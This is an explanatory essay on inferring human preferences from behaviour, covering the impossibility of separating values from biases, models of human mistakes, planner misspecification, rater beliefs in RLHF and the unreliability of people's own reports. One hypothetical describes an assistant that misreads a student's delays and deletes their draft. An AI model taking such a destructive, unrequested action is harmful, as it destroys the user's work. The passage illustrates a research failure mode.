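Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, and they also prove the regret bound. They prove the simplicity results only for programming languages in which the conversions above add at most c bits. One could invent a language in which the right explanation of Maya's behaviour is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open question.

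The size of c also matters. If a degenerate pair is ten bits longer than the right one, it is about a thousand times less probable under the prior. In a review published by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one of the three reviewers of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) pointed out that c could be large and asked for an upper limit on it.

For simplicity to lead an AI system astray, the right explanation must also be noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative:

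- A reasonable explanation has to state how biased a person is in every situation. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. It isn't enough to know that this bias exists. The explanation must also give its size, and say why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- Judgements about what counts as rational vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person after hearing an argument or the same questions in a different order. To choose one explanation is therefore to add information about whoever is judging.
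- People have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to wants for a very long time and have not found one.

All three points face a good objection. The right explanation may be very complex, but so is Maya's behaviour, and only the relative length of the explanations matters. The degenerate pairs contain her whole policy, so they are always slightly longer than the shortest program that produces it. If that program computes what she wants and then applies her actual biases, the right explanation is slightly shorter than the degenerate ones. The long search also proves little, since physicists haven't finished their search for simple laws and few people conclude that no such laws exist.

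The reply is that the right explanation must produce both Maya's behaviour and a measure of her bias in every situation. Unless a short program can work out the bias from the behaviour, the right explanation has to be longer than the policy alone. The NIPS reviewer who had asked about the constant had also called this assumption unjustified, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The reply is still not a proof, because nobody has shown that no such program exists.

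Even so, the conjecture is probably true. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. The shortest program for Maya's behaviour would then describe habits, drives and reflexes, with no part labelled "reward". Someone would still have to decide which parts to serve and which to correct. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* raises a parallel problem in philosophy: almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that divides the agent into different parts, and no evidence can distinguish the two theories.

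Explanations of a person that predict the same behaviour can recommend very different actions. A commenter beneath the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes two AI systems whose conclusions can both fit what people do. One infers that people don't really want coffee and drink it because of some limitation. The other infers that people want heroin, because they would enjoy it if they tried it, and that not trying it is their mistake. This difference in recommended actions answers another objection, that the argument proves too much because physicists also choose between theories with identical predictions and have no trouble. The essay gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence will ever favour one theory over the other, but this is harmless because anyone can use either to make the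 same predictions.

### Why more situations are not enough

Most other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Adding 10 to every reward or doubling them all leaves the best policy unchanged, so it doesn't matter which version is right. Researchers can detect the differences that do matter by watching a perfect planner in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the ambiguity between planner and reward function is worse because observing more environments may not resolve it. The policy in their theorem already covers every situation in the model, and it is still compatible with every reward function.

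Maya's day-ahead choices could mean that she is present-biased, or that she is a perfect planner who enjoys making responsible requests in the afternoon and scrolling at night. We dismiss the second explanation because people rarely have such tastes, but we didn't learn that from her choices.

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) works through a similar case. A person bids for chocolate after hearing a random number and bids higher when the number is high. This could be the same anchoring bias as in the experiment with social security numbers, or the person could enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. They may also react to the word "sweet" and not only to the taste. Armstrong lists six combinations of biases and preferences that produce identical bids. Picking out the right one takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids don't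 contain.

The obvious next experiment is to let the person choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching it would pick a low one to get both the enjoyment and a low price. Someone with a bias would try to cancel it, or pick at random if unaware of it. Armstrong replies that this reasoning assumes that people want money, are fairly good at getting it, and would want to remove a bias they knew about. Those assumptions are true of humans, but an AI system can't learn them from observation alone.

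In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower result about people who misjudge their own experiences. Suppose an app gives Maya a good evening 60% of the time, but she remembers half of the bad evenings as good. Her choices will then follow the same pattern as those of someone who remembers accurately and whose app gives a good evening 80% of the time. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, classifiers given only the choices did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of user apart.

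Active experiments can sometimes separate values from mistakes. People with confirmation bias discount a failure more heavily the more strongly they expected success. If an observer repeatedly makes a favourite option fail, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two groups almost completely. But the test cannot identify a user who overlooks some successes and notices every failure. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users, and they would strictly prohibit fabricated outcomes. The test also depends on considering only a few types of user, because someone who enjoys retrying a failing app would look just like someone with confirmation bias.

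Existing methods often work well enough in practice, as one of the NIPS reviewers argued when objecting that Armstrong and Mindermann make strong claims about people without any human data. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning that assume people maximise expected reward. In their largest example, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But route choice is an example of Christiano's narrow case. Drivers mostly do want to arrive quickly and safely, so assuming they plan well does little harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that designers will never realistically remove all ambiguity and misspecification "except possibly in very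 narrow domains".

### Normative assumptions

People judge what others want and when they are making mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Yet the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. An AI system needs these normative assumptions too.

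Even "people usually act in line with their own interests" is a normative assumption. It rules out the reversed explanation of Maya's behaviour, which observation alone cannot do. Stronger assumptions let researchers infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who learn to choose better over time. If researchers assume only that a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, they can infer which action the person prefers in each situation, but they cannot, in general, infer how the other actions compare. If they assume Boltzmann noise, they can limit the error in their estimate of the whole reward function.

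A few weak assumptions probably won't be enough to separate values from mistakes. Banning the three degenerate pairs by name would be easy, but similar pairs would remain. Armstrong gives the example of an almost perfectly rational person with a slight tendency to name prices far from any number they have just heard. This description is false of real people, but it is probably simpler than a true one, which has to include all their other biases.

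*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests that useful assumptions all give access to the judgements people make about themselves and others, such as "he's being silly" or "I'm irrational around them". It proposes three ways to learn these judgements. The first is to treat regret and surprise as signs that things did not go as someone expected. If Maya wakes up and wishes she had slept, the assistant counts the late night as a mistake. The second is to trust certain statements in certain circumstances. A relaxed, sober person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than a worker with an insecure job speaking to the whole office. The third is to look directly at people's mental models.

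Expressions of regret and statements are also behaviour, so a complete policy would already include them. The designers add the rule for interpreting them. Without that rule, Maya's groan in the morning doesn't show regret, because she might enjoy groaning.

Designers could also train a system on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do this in *Supervised Reward Inference*, which accepts the impossibility result. The method doesn't require a description of the planner, but the behaviour must be of the same kind in training and in use. Researchers can set the reward for a robot task themselves, but someone would first have to decide which rewards were correct for Maya's behaviour at midnight.

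The essay *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". It argues that people's assumptions about each other are similar enough for an AI system to extract them and apply them to anyone. A commenter objected that the methods people use to infer each other's wants are just as hard to identify from behaviour as the wants themselves. The commenter added that people misjudge each other and would often change their minds on reflection, so a system that copied their methods would copy their errors. The essay's author agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but didn't think either task was insoluble, because researchers can look at more than behaviour.

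### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet.

A poker player who calls Bob's bet may want money and expect to win, because the cards make it unlikely that Bob has the winning hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope that a big win will put him in a good mood, and call because his confidence convinces her that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

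Now suppose Alice is a computer program and we can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. It seems clear that the first version wants money and the second wants Bob to win. This conclusion is consistent with the theorem, which is about what we can infer from a policy alone, because two programs with the same policy can work differently inside.

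If Alice is human, watching her for longer would probably settle the question without our seeing her code. We could see how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that this works because we already assume so much about what people are like. A possible agent could want Bob and still act like a money-lover in every situation, but we would never think of it as human.

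Reading the code requires assuming that the names in the program mean what they appear to mean. The variable "P_win" might not hold a chance of winning, and the programmer could have swapped the names of the two estimates. This is the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. Human brains have no variable names at all. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain imaging could help, since it partly shows how the brain handles particular concepts and images. The commenter on the earlier essay predicted that most neuroscientists would say their models and data aren't good enough for this and aren't improving very fast.

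A person's brain also contains models of other people. When Maya imagines what her sister would say about the phone, her brain models her sister, including her sister's opinion that Maya should be asleep. Researchers who found this opinion in a brain scan would still need a rule for deciding whether it was one of Maya's own values.

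## Choosing or learning the model of mistakes

Whatever normative assumptions designers make, they still need a particular planner. They can assume that people are rational apart from random noise, build in specific biases that psychologists have measured, or train a planner on data about how people choose.

| Option | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assume noisy rationality | Only a noise level, β | The person usually picks the worse option, or errs in a pattern |
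| Write in specific biases | Knowledge of which biases the person has and roughly how strong they are | The list contains the wrong bias or omits an important one |
| Learn the planner | Many choices in similar tasks, plus known rewards for some tasks or a presumption that the person plans fairly well | The person plans differently in different tasks, or the learned planner is too inaccurate |

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A noisy-rational model can't distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. An assistant that attributes the delay to present bias may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the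 draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Designers who want to write in biases need a common format for them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the *Bellman update*, the standard rule for valuing actions by their consequences:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

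The value V of a situation s is what the best action a brings on average: an immediate reward r, plus the value of the next situation s′ multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A perfect planner starts with any guess about the values and applies the rule until they stop changing. Each part of the rule can go wrong in its own way:

- **The choice of the best action.** Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives the Boltzmann model.
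- **The probabilities.** People who overestimate their control treat likely outcomes as even likelier. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, for example, turns an 80% chance into 94%. Optimists give extra weight to good outcomes.
- **The reward.** People may feel losses more keenly than gains, and barely notice the difference between large amounts.
- **The sum.** Some people judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted.
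- **The discounting.** A short-sighted person has a lower γ, or looks only a few steps ahead.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias, so they knew the true rewards. They then applied Bayes' rule to the simulated behaviour, using either the correct planner or the Boltzmann model. In small random environments, wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise often gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior, because it led to confident errors, which their measure penalises heavily. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to reach the larger one. Assuming Boltzmann noise leads to the conclusion that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

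Designers may not need to know the exact strength of a bias. In many of the simulations, a planner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann model. So did a planner that represented short-sightedness as a low γ when the person was really looking only a few steps ahead.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that, with enough data and the correct planner, a bias can make people's rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality does. In the random environments, this was true at some strength for every bias they tested except the one affecting gains and losses. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

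A perfect planner often does the same thing under many different reward functions. Suppose sleep is better for Maya than scrolling by either 1 or 2 units. If she planned perfectly, she would sleep every night in both cases, and we could never tell which was true by watching her. If she has Boltzmann noise with β = 1, she sleeps on 73% of nights in the first case and 88% in the second, so we could probably tell after a few months. Chan and colleagues use a two-action example like this to prove that a Boltzmann planner's behavior can reveal everything about the reward function in cases where a perfect planner's behavior reveals nothing.

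They found a similar effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two others. The four possible reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the inference was hardly better than a guess. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged calmly or swerved off the road to overtake, depending on how much speed mattered. For this driver, the inference typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%, up from 25% beforehand.

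This is a reason to model biases carefully. An observer needs the right planner to get the extra information, and with the wrong one can draw confident but mistaken conclusions from the same varied behaviour.

### Learning the planner from data

Researchers don't know every human bias, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. They could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduced someone's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

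Since any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, they needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't exclude an explanation with every sign reversed, so they added one of two further assumptions:

1. The researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks. They train the network on those tasks and then use it to infer the rewards in the others.
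2. The person is close to optimal. The researchers first train the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjust it and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around small mazes: a perfect planner, five biased planners, and a noisy version of each. Every method had 8,000 examples of behaviour. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned.

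| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Network trained to plan with Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network and rewards learned together, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Network and rewards learned together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming Boltzmann noise. But the network only approximated planning, which lowered the score by about as much as learning raised it. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score from about 87% to 98%. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners on all five biased people without noise. It did badly when people were noisy, scoring 9% on the plain Boltzmann planner. An exact planner with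 a slightly wrong bias can therefore be better than a flexible one, provided it allows for noise.

Better predictions again did not mean better rewards. For the perfect planner, the network without the near-optimal start predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The network with that start predicted 64%. The exact calculation inferred the best rewards but predicted only 26% of the moves. These mazes often have several equally good moves, which lowers all the prediction scores, but a developer who chose a method by predictive accuracy would still have picked the wrong one.

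These results are from 2019, and better networks should reduce the approximation error, but the assumptions are harder to improve. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Researchers could learn how Maya plans by giving her puzzles with a stated goal, but she may well plan better when solving a puzzle at noon than in bed at midnight.

### When a reward function survives a wrong planner

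Since no planner for human beings will be exactly right, designers need to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate give exact conditions. Let p be the person's true planner, q the planner the designers assume, and R the true reward function. With unlimited data, the method finds a reward function R̂ that explains the behaviour under the assumed planner:

$$q(\hat{R}) = p(R)$$

The assumed planner is *robust* to the true one if the following hold:

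1. Whenever q(R₁) = p(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Whenever q(R₁) = q(R₂), they are also equivalent, so the method works when the assumed planner is right.
3. Every policy that p can produce is one that q can produce, so the data never contradict the model outright.
4. The two planners differ for at least one reward function, since otherwise there is no error to survive.

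Two reward functions can be called equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that, under either definition, an error is harmless only if the person behaves exactly as the assumed planner would with an equivalent reward function.

The Boltzmann model recovers the best policies if the person takes every available action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. It recovers the full ranking of policies only if the person really is a Boltzmann planner and the designers are right about everything except possibly β. A model that assumes perfect planning isn't robust to any error.

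Suppose Maya can sleep, read a book or scroll on her phone, and these are worth 3, 2 and 0 to her. Because of her habits, she sleeps on half of her nights and splits the rest evenly between the book and the phone. Under the Boltzmann model, we would correctly infer that sleep is best, since she chooses it most often, but wrongly infer that the book and the phone are equally good, since she chooses them equally often. An assistant with this reward function would be useful on most nights, but when she can't sleep, it would have no reason to suggest the book over the phone.

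The condition on the best actions is weak enough that many biased people meet it, though the Maya who prefers sleep but mostly scrolls does not.

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor (γ) or to a wrong account of what each action leads to. Suppose someone with γ = 0.9 is equally likely to choose a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2.87 in ten steps. If the designers assume γ = 0.95, they will infer that the later reward is only 1.67 and treat the two options as equal. But discounted at γ = 0.95, the actual later reward of 2.87 is worth 1.72 now, so waiting is better. Skalse and Abate were surprised by this result, because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the result should apply to most models of behaviour.

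### Small errors in the planner

The conditions above require exact equivalence, but in practice an almost correct reward function might be good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the reward. It measures the planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different.

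Their first answer is no. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any assumed planner and any finite set of observations, there is a true planner arbitrarily close to the assumed one that makes the inferred reward badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the best number for them is θ. We see them pick 1 and infer that θ is near 1. But θ is really near 0, and people with such a low θ are a billion times more drawn to numbers within a tiny distance of 1. That range is so narrow that this quirk barely changes their overall behaviour, but our only observation falls inside it.

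Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to fall exactly where the data are. They also prove a positive result. If θ stands for the true reward parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\theta} - \theta\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D_{KL}\bigl(p(\theta)\,\|\,q(\theta)\bigr)$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward. The right side averages the divergence between the planners over the situations the person encounters. Halving this average therefore halves the upper bound on the expected squared error.

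The main condition is *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least c everywhere as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid in which the condition fails, because going up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

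Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. For a Boltzmann planner with two options and β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing one of them. This is 0.16 when P is 80% but only about 0.01 when P is 99%, so the guarantee is about 16 times weaker if the possible rewards include ones that make the planner choose the same option 99% of the time, rather than at most 80%.

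A bigger difficulty is that the bound compares the two planners at the true reward, which the designers are trying to find. The version of Maya who values sleep at 5 and scrolling at 3.05, but counts delayed rewards at a third of their value, scrolls on 80% of nights. A Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and the same values would scroll on only 12%. The Boltzmann model is therefore badly wrong about her, but the designers can't see this because, with other rewards, it fits her nights exactly.

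Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's location using planners that ranged from a near-perfect player to the imitation network itself. The estimates were more accurate when the planner was closer to the real players, and small errors in the planner never produced a terrible estimate.

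This result is encouraging, but the only unknown in Lunar Lander was the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate point out that their negative results may not hold when designers can rule out most reward functions in advance. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one event carries reward. Lunar Lander is much closer to such a case than Maya's evening is.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. Doubling every reward changes the squared distance but not what the person wants, and two reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders can be very close if all their numbers are small. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, scales both reward functions to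 the same size and compares them. It runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when the rankings match. Using this measure, they conclude that very mild errors in the planner can cause very large errors in the reward.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. Hong and colleagues show that a more accurate model of how a person plans leads to more accurate inferred rewards when the reward function is simple and the planner behaves smoothly. Skalse and Abate show that this isn't guaranteed in general. An assistant inferring what Maya wants from her evenings is closer to the general case, so its designers shouldn't assume that a nearly correct model of her planning is good enough.

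### Estimating what people notice

Some mistakes come from what people fail to notice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. The chance that the driver attends to a set of objects C is

$$P(C) \propto e^{V(C) - |C| + \lambda \cdot \phi(C)}$$

V(C) is how well the driver would really do by planning as if only the objects in C existed, and |C| is the number of those objects, which represents mental effort. The last term is the bias, where φ counts objects of each kind, such as ice patches, and λ measures how strongly the driver tends to notice or ignore them. The method searches for the λ that makes the observed driving most probable.

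Banerjee and colleagues first simulated 1,000 drivers, each making 125 trips in a simple grid. They recovered the drivers' biases about ice and traffic cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well. Because hitting a parked car is so bad, drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, and their driving reveals little about it. Biases about the most dangerous objects may therefore be the hardest to measure.

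They also tried ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on a driver who tended to overlook ice. The method could fit the driving only by treating the driver as someone who liked ice. Even with random errors, an adjustable discount factor and extra rewards for ice, the fitted driver was more erratic than the real one and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The fitted driver also favoured one of two ice patches that the real driver crossed about equally often.

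A larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The researchers simulated 215 drivers and recovered each one's biases from 80 short trips, about 12 minutes of driving in total. However, all the drivers were simulated, and the method was given their reward function and estimated only the planner. An assistant for Maya would have to estimate both. If she stops noticing the clock once a video starts, her late nights are weak evidence about how she ranks scrolling and sleep. But an assistant that sees only her phone use could equally conclude that she doesn't care about the time.

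### What raters believe about the AI system

People who rate AI systems during training can also have false beliefs, including about the system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car actually drives badly, training it on that preference could lead it to drive off the cliff.

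In their model, raters judge each action by how well they expect the AI system to carry on afterwards. The ideal belief about this is the one whose ratings produce the best system after training. If a rater's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward, or 10δ when γ = 0.9, provided the ratings are free of noise and the system follows all of them.

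Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in a small grid with cliffs. They varied how often the simulated system moved at random and how often the raters believed it did. Correct beliefs gave the best results in three of the four cases. In the exception, the system moved at random 10% of the time, and raters who thought it never did produced a better result than raters who knew the true rate. In this grid, underestimating a capable system did more harm than overestimating an error-prone one. When the system never moved at random, the average score was 7.92 with correct beliefs, but 3.49 when raters expected random moves 10% of the time. When it moved at random half the time, the score fell only from −7.36 to −8.45 if raters believed it never did.

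To test whether real raters are affected, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare pairs of driving videos. Every video showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

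Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. For two people picked at random, one from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers was 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study therefore shows that beliefs about a system can shift ratings, but not how much they distort ratings in ordinary training.

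A reward model that leaves out these beliefs will treat distrust of the car as a preference for slow driving. It may then make a later, more skilful car drive slowly unnecessarily. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about known limitations, or regularly showing them how the current system behaves. They add that the examples must be representative, because a developer could otherwise steer the ratings by hiding the system's failures.

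## Asking people what they want

If observing Maya's nights doesn't show whether she values sleep or scrolling more, the obvious next step is to ask her. One answer might settle what years of observation leave open. Nobody has more authority over what she wants, but her answers can still be inaccurate. Speaking is behaviour too, so a system that uses her answers needs a model of how she gets from what she wants to what she says.

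Suppose Maya is equally likely to prefer sleep or scrolling. If she prefers sleep, she says so 90% of the time, and if she prefers scrolling, she still says "sleep" 60% of the time because it is the respectable answer. Hearing "sleep" once then raises the probability that she prefers it from 50% to only 60%. If her errors were independent from day to day, hearing the same answer on ten days would raise it to about 98%. But if every answer comes from the same wish to look sensible, the later answers add almost nothing to the first, and a system that assumes independent errors will become overconfident.

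People's answers about what they want can be unreliable. Psychologists have documented people giving false reasons for what they did, defending choices they never made, mispredicting what will satisfy them, and forming some preferences only when asked.

### Wrong accounts of one's reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position (Wu, *Aligning to Illusions*, 2026). When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

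People also reported influences that weren't there. In another of the 1977 experiments, students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior as an onlooker would, from general ideas about what causes what.

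The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accepted that their studies couldn't show people are never right. Critics reanalysed a follow-up study and found that participants had some access to the causes of their behaviour. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes how the debate then stalled. The standard test compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with observers' guesses, but too many things besides introspection affect how well the two match.

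*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might report accurately that she compared the stockings and chose the last pair, without knowing that its position had swayed her. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help value learning much, because a system needs to know the causes to predict what she'll want next. If she says she chose the pair for its finer knit and the system believes her, it will look for finer knits even though the pair's position influenced her choice.

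### Defending a choice one did not make

With the stockings, researchers had to infer that people's reasons were false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues designed a 2005 experiment in which they could be sure. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter then showed people the face they had chosen and asked for their reasons. For three others, the experimenter also asked for their reasons, but used a card trick to show them the face they had rejected.

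Participants noticed 13% of the swaps immediately and 26% in total, counting those they mentioned later. When they didn't notice a swap, they gave reasons for choosing a face they hadn't chosen. Independent raters found these explanations just as emotional, specific and certain as explanations of real choices. The researchers call the effect *choice blindness*. Johansson and colleagues report a detection rate of 27.5% in a second study with 80 people. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, found that participants noticed 16.9% of 160 swaps immediately, but 24 of the 32 participants had reported at least one by the end.

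Some people may notice the swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) tested this with a computer version of the task, in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and faced eight swaps each. They objected to 56.4% of the swaps immediately. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to point out the affected pairs. Including these later identifications, participants caught 92.1% of the swaps, and they rarely picked out a pair that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, when the wrong picture appeared, even on trials where they didn't object. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

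Swaps were easier to catch in this version because there was no card trick and people had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice. The usable pupil recordings also cover only 16 of the few swaps that nobody ever identified, which is too few to establish what happened in those cases. Still, I expect covert detection to explain a good part of the original result.

People who notice an error and keep quiet would probably correct it if whoever collects the reports gave them an easy way to object, but people who don't notice the error can't correct it. A fluent explanation isn't evidence of a real choice in either case. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't picked.

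### Knowing what and knowing why

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment to test whether people do better with help. They followed one of each person's three swaps with a guided interview. The interviewer helped the participant recall the moment of choosing, asked what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling, and steered them away from general justifications. Participants detected 80% of the swaps that came with an interview. Without one, the results were similar to those of the original experiment.

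Part of that improvement may come from the set-up, because the photograph lay face down during the guided interviews, whereas in the other trials people explained their choice while looking at the wrong face. Detecting a swap also shows only that someone remembers which face they chose. They could remember every glance and still not know that they tend to favour whichever face they see last.

Petitmengin and colleagues separate the criteria behind a decision from the process of making it. Someone getting dressed may know that they want to be comfortable, but not notice that they decided by imagining an hour's walk in their new shoes. Their interviews aim to recover this process.

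For value learning, a more useful distinction is between knowing what one wants and knowing why. The silent participants in the pupil experiment generally remembered which picture they had picked, even though most of them had made up reasons for choosing the other one. Similarly, Maya may be right that she wants sleep more than the feed but wrong about what draws her to the feed. That mistake would matter once her assistant could offer her alternatives, such as a news digest or a quiet hour after dinner. Since people are less reliable about why they want something than about which option they prefer, the assistant could test Maya's reasons by asking her to choose between options. If she says she scrolls for the news, it could ask whether she would take the digest over the quiet hour.

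### Mispredicting one's own satisfaction

To answer many questions about what they want, people must predict how they will feel, which is called *affective forecasting*. In a well-known 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. The academics expected a large difference in happiness between the two outcomes. Among academics who had recently been through the decision, the difference was much smaller. The two groups were different people, which weakens the comparison. Another objection, raised by Linda Levine and colleagues in 2012, is that people may predict how they will feel about the event, while researchers measure how they later feel in general.

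Everyday tastes cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes they will still want apples. Although this person correctly reports what they want now, an assistant that shops a day ahead will buy the wrong fruit. The essay presents this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

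For Maya, that means asking again afterwards. If she says in the evening that an early night will make tomorrow better, the assistant can ask her the next afternoon whether it did. Each answer takes a day, and the method works only for things she has already tried.

### Preferences that the question creates

People sometimes have no settled preference until somebody asks for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites *preference reversals*, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these reversals in 1971 in experiments with gambles. When offered a likely small win or an unlikely large one, many people chose the likely win but put a higher price on the other gamble. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but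 reproduced it.

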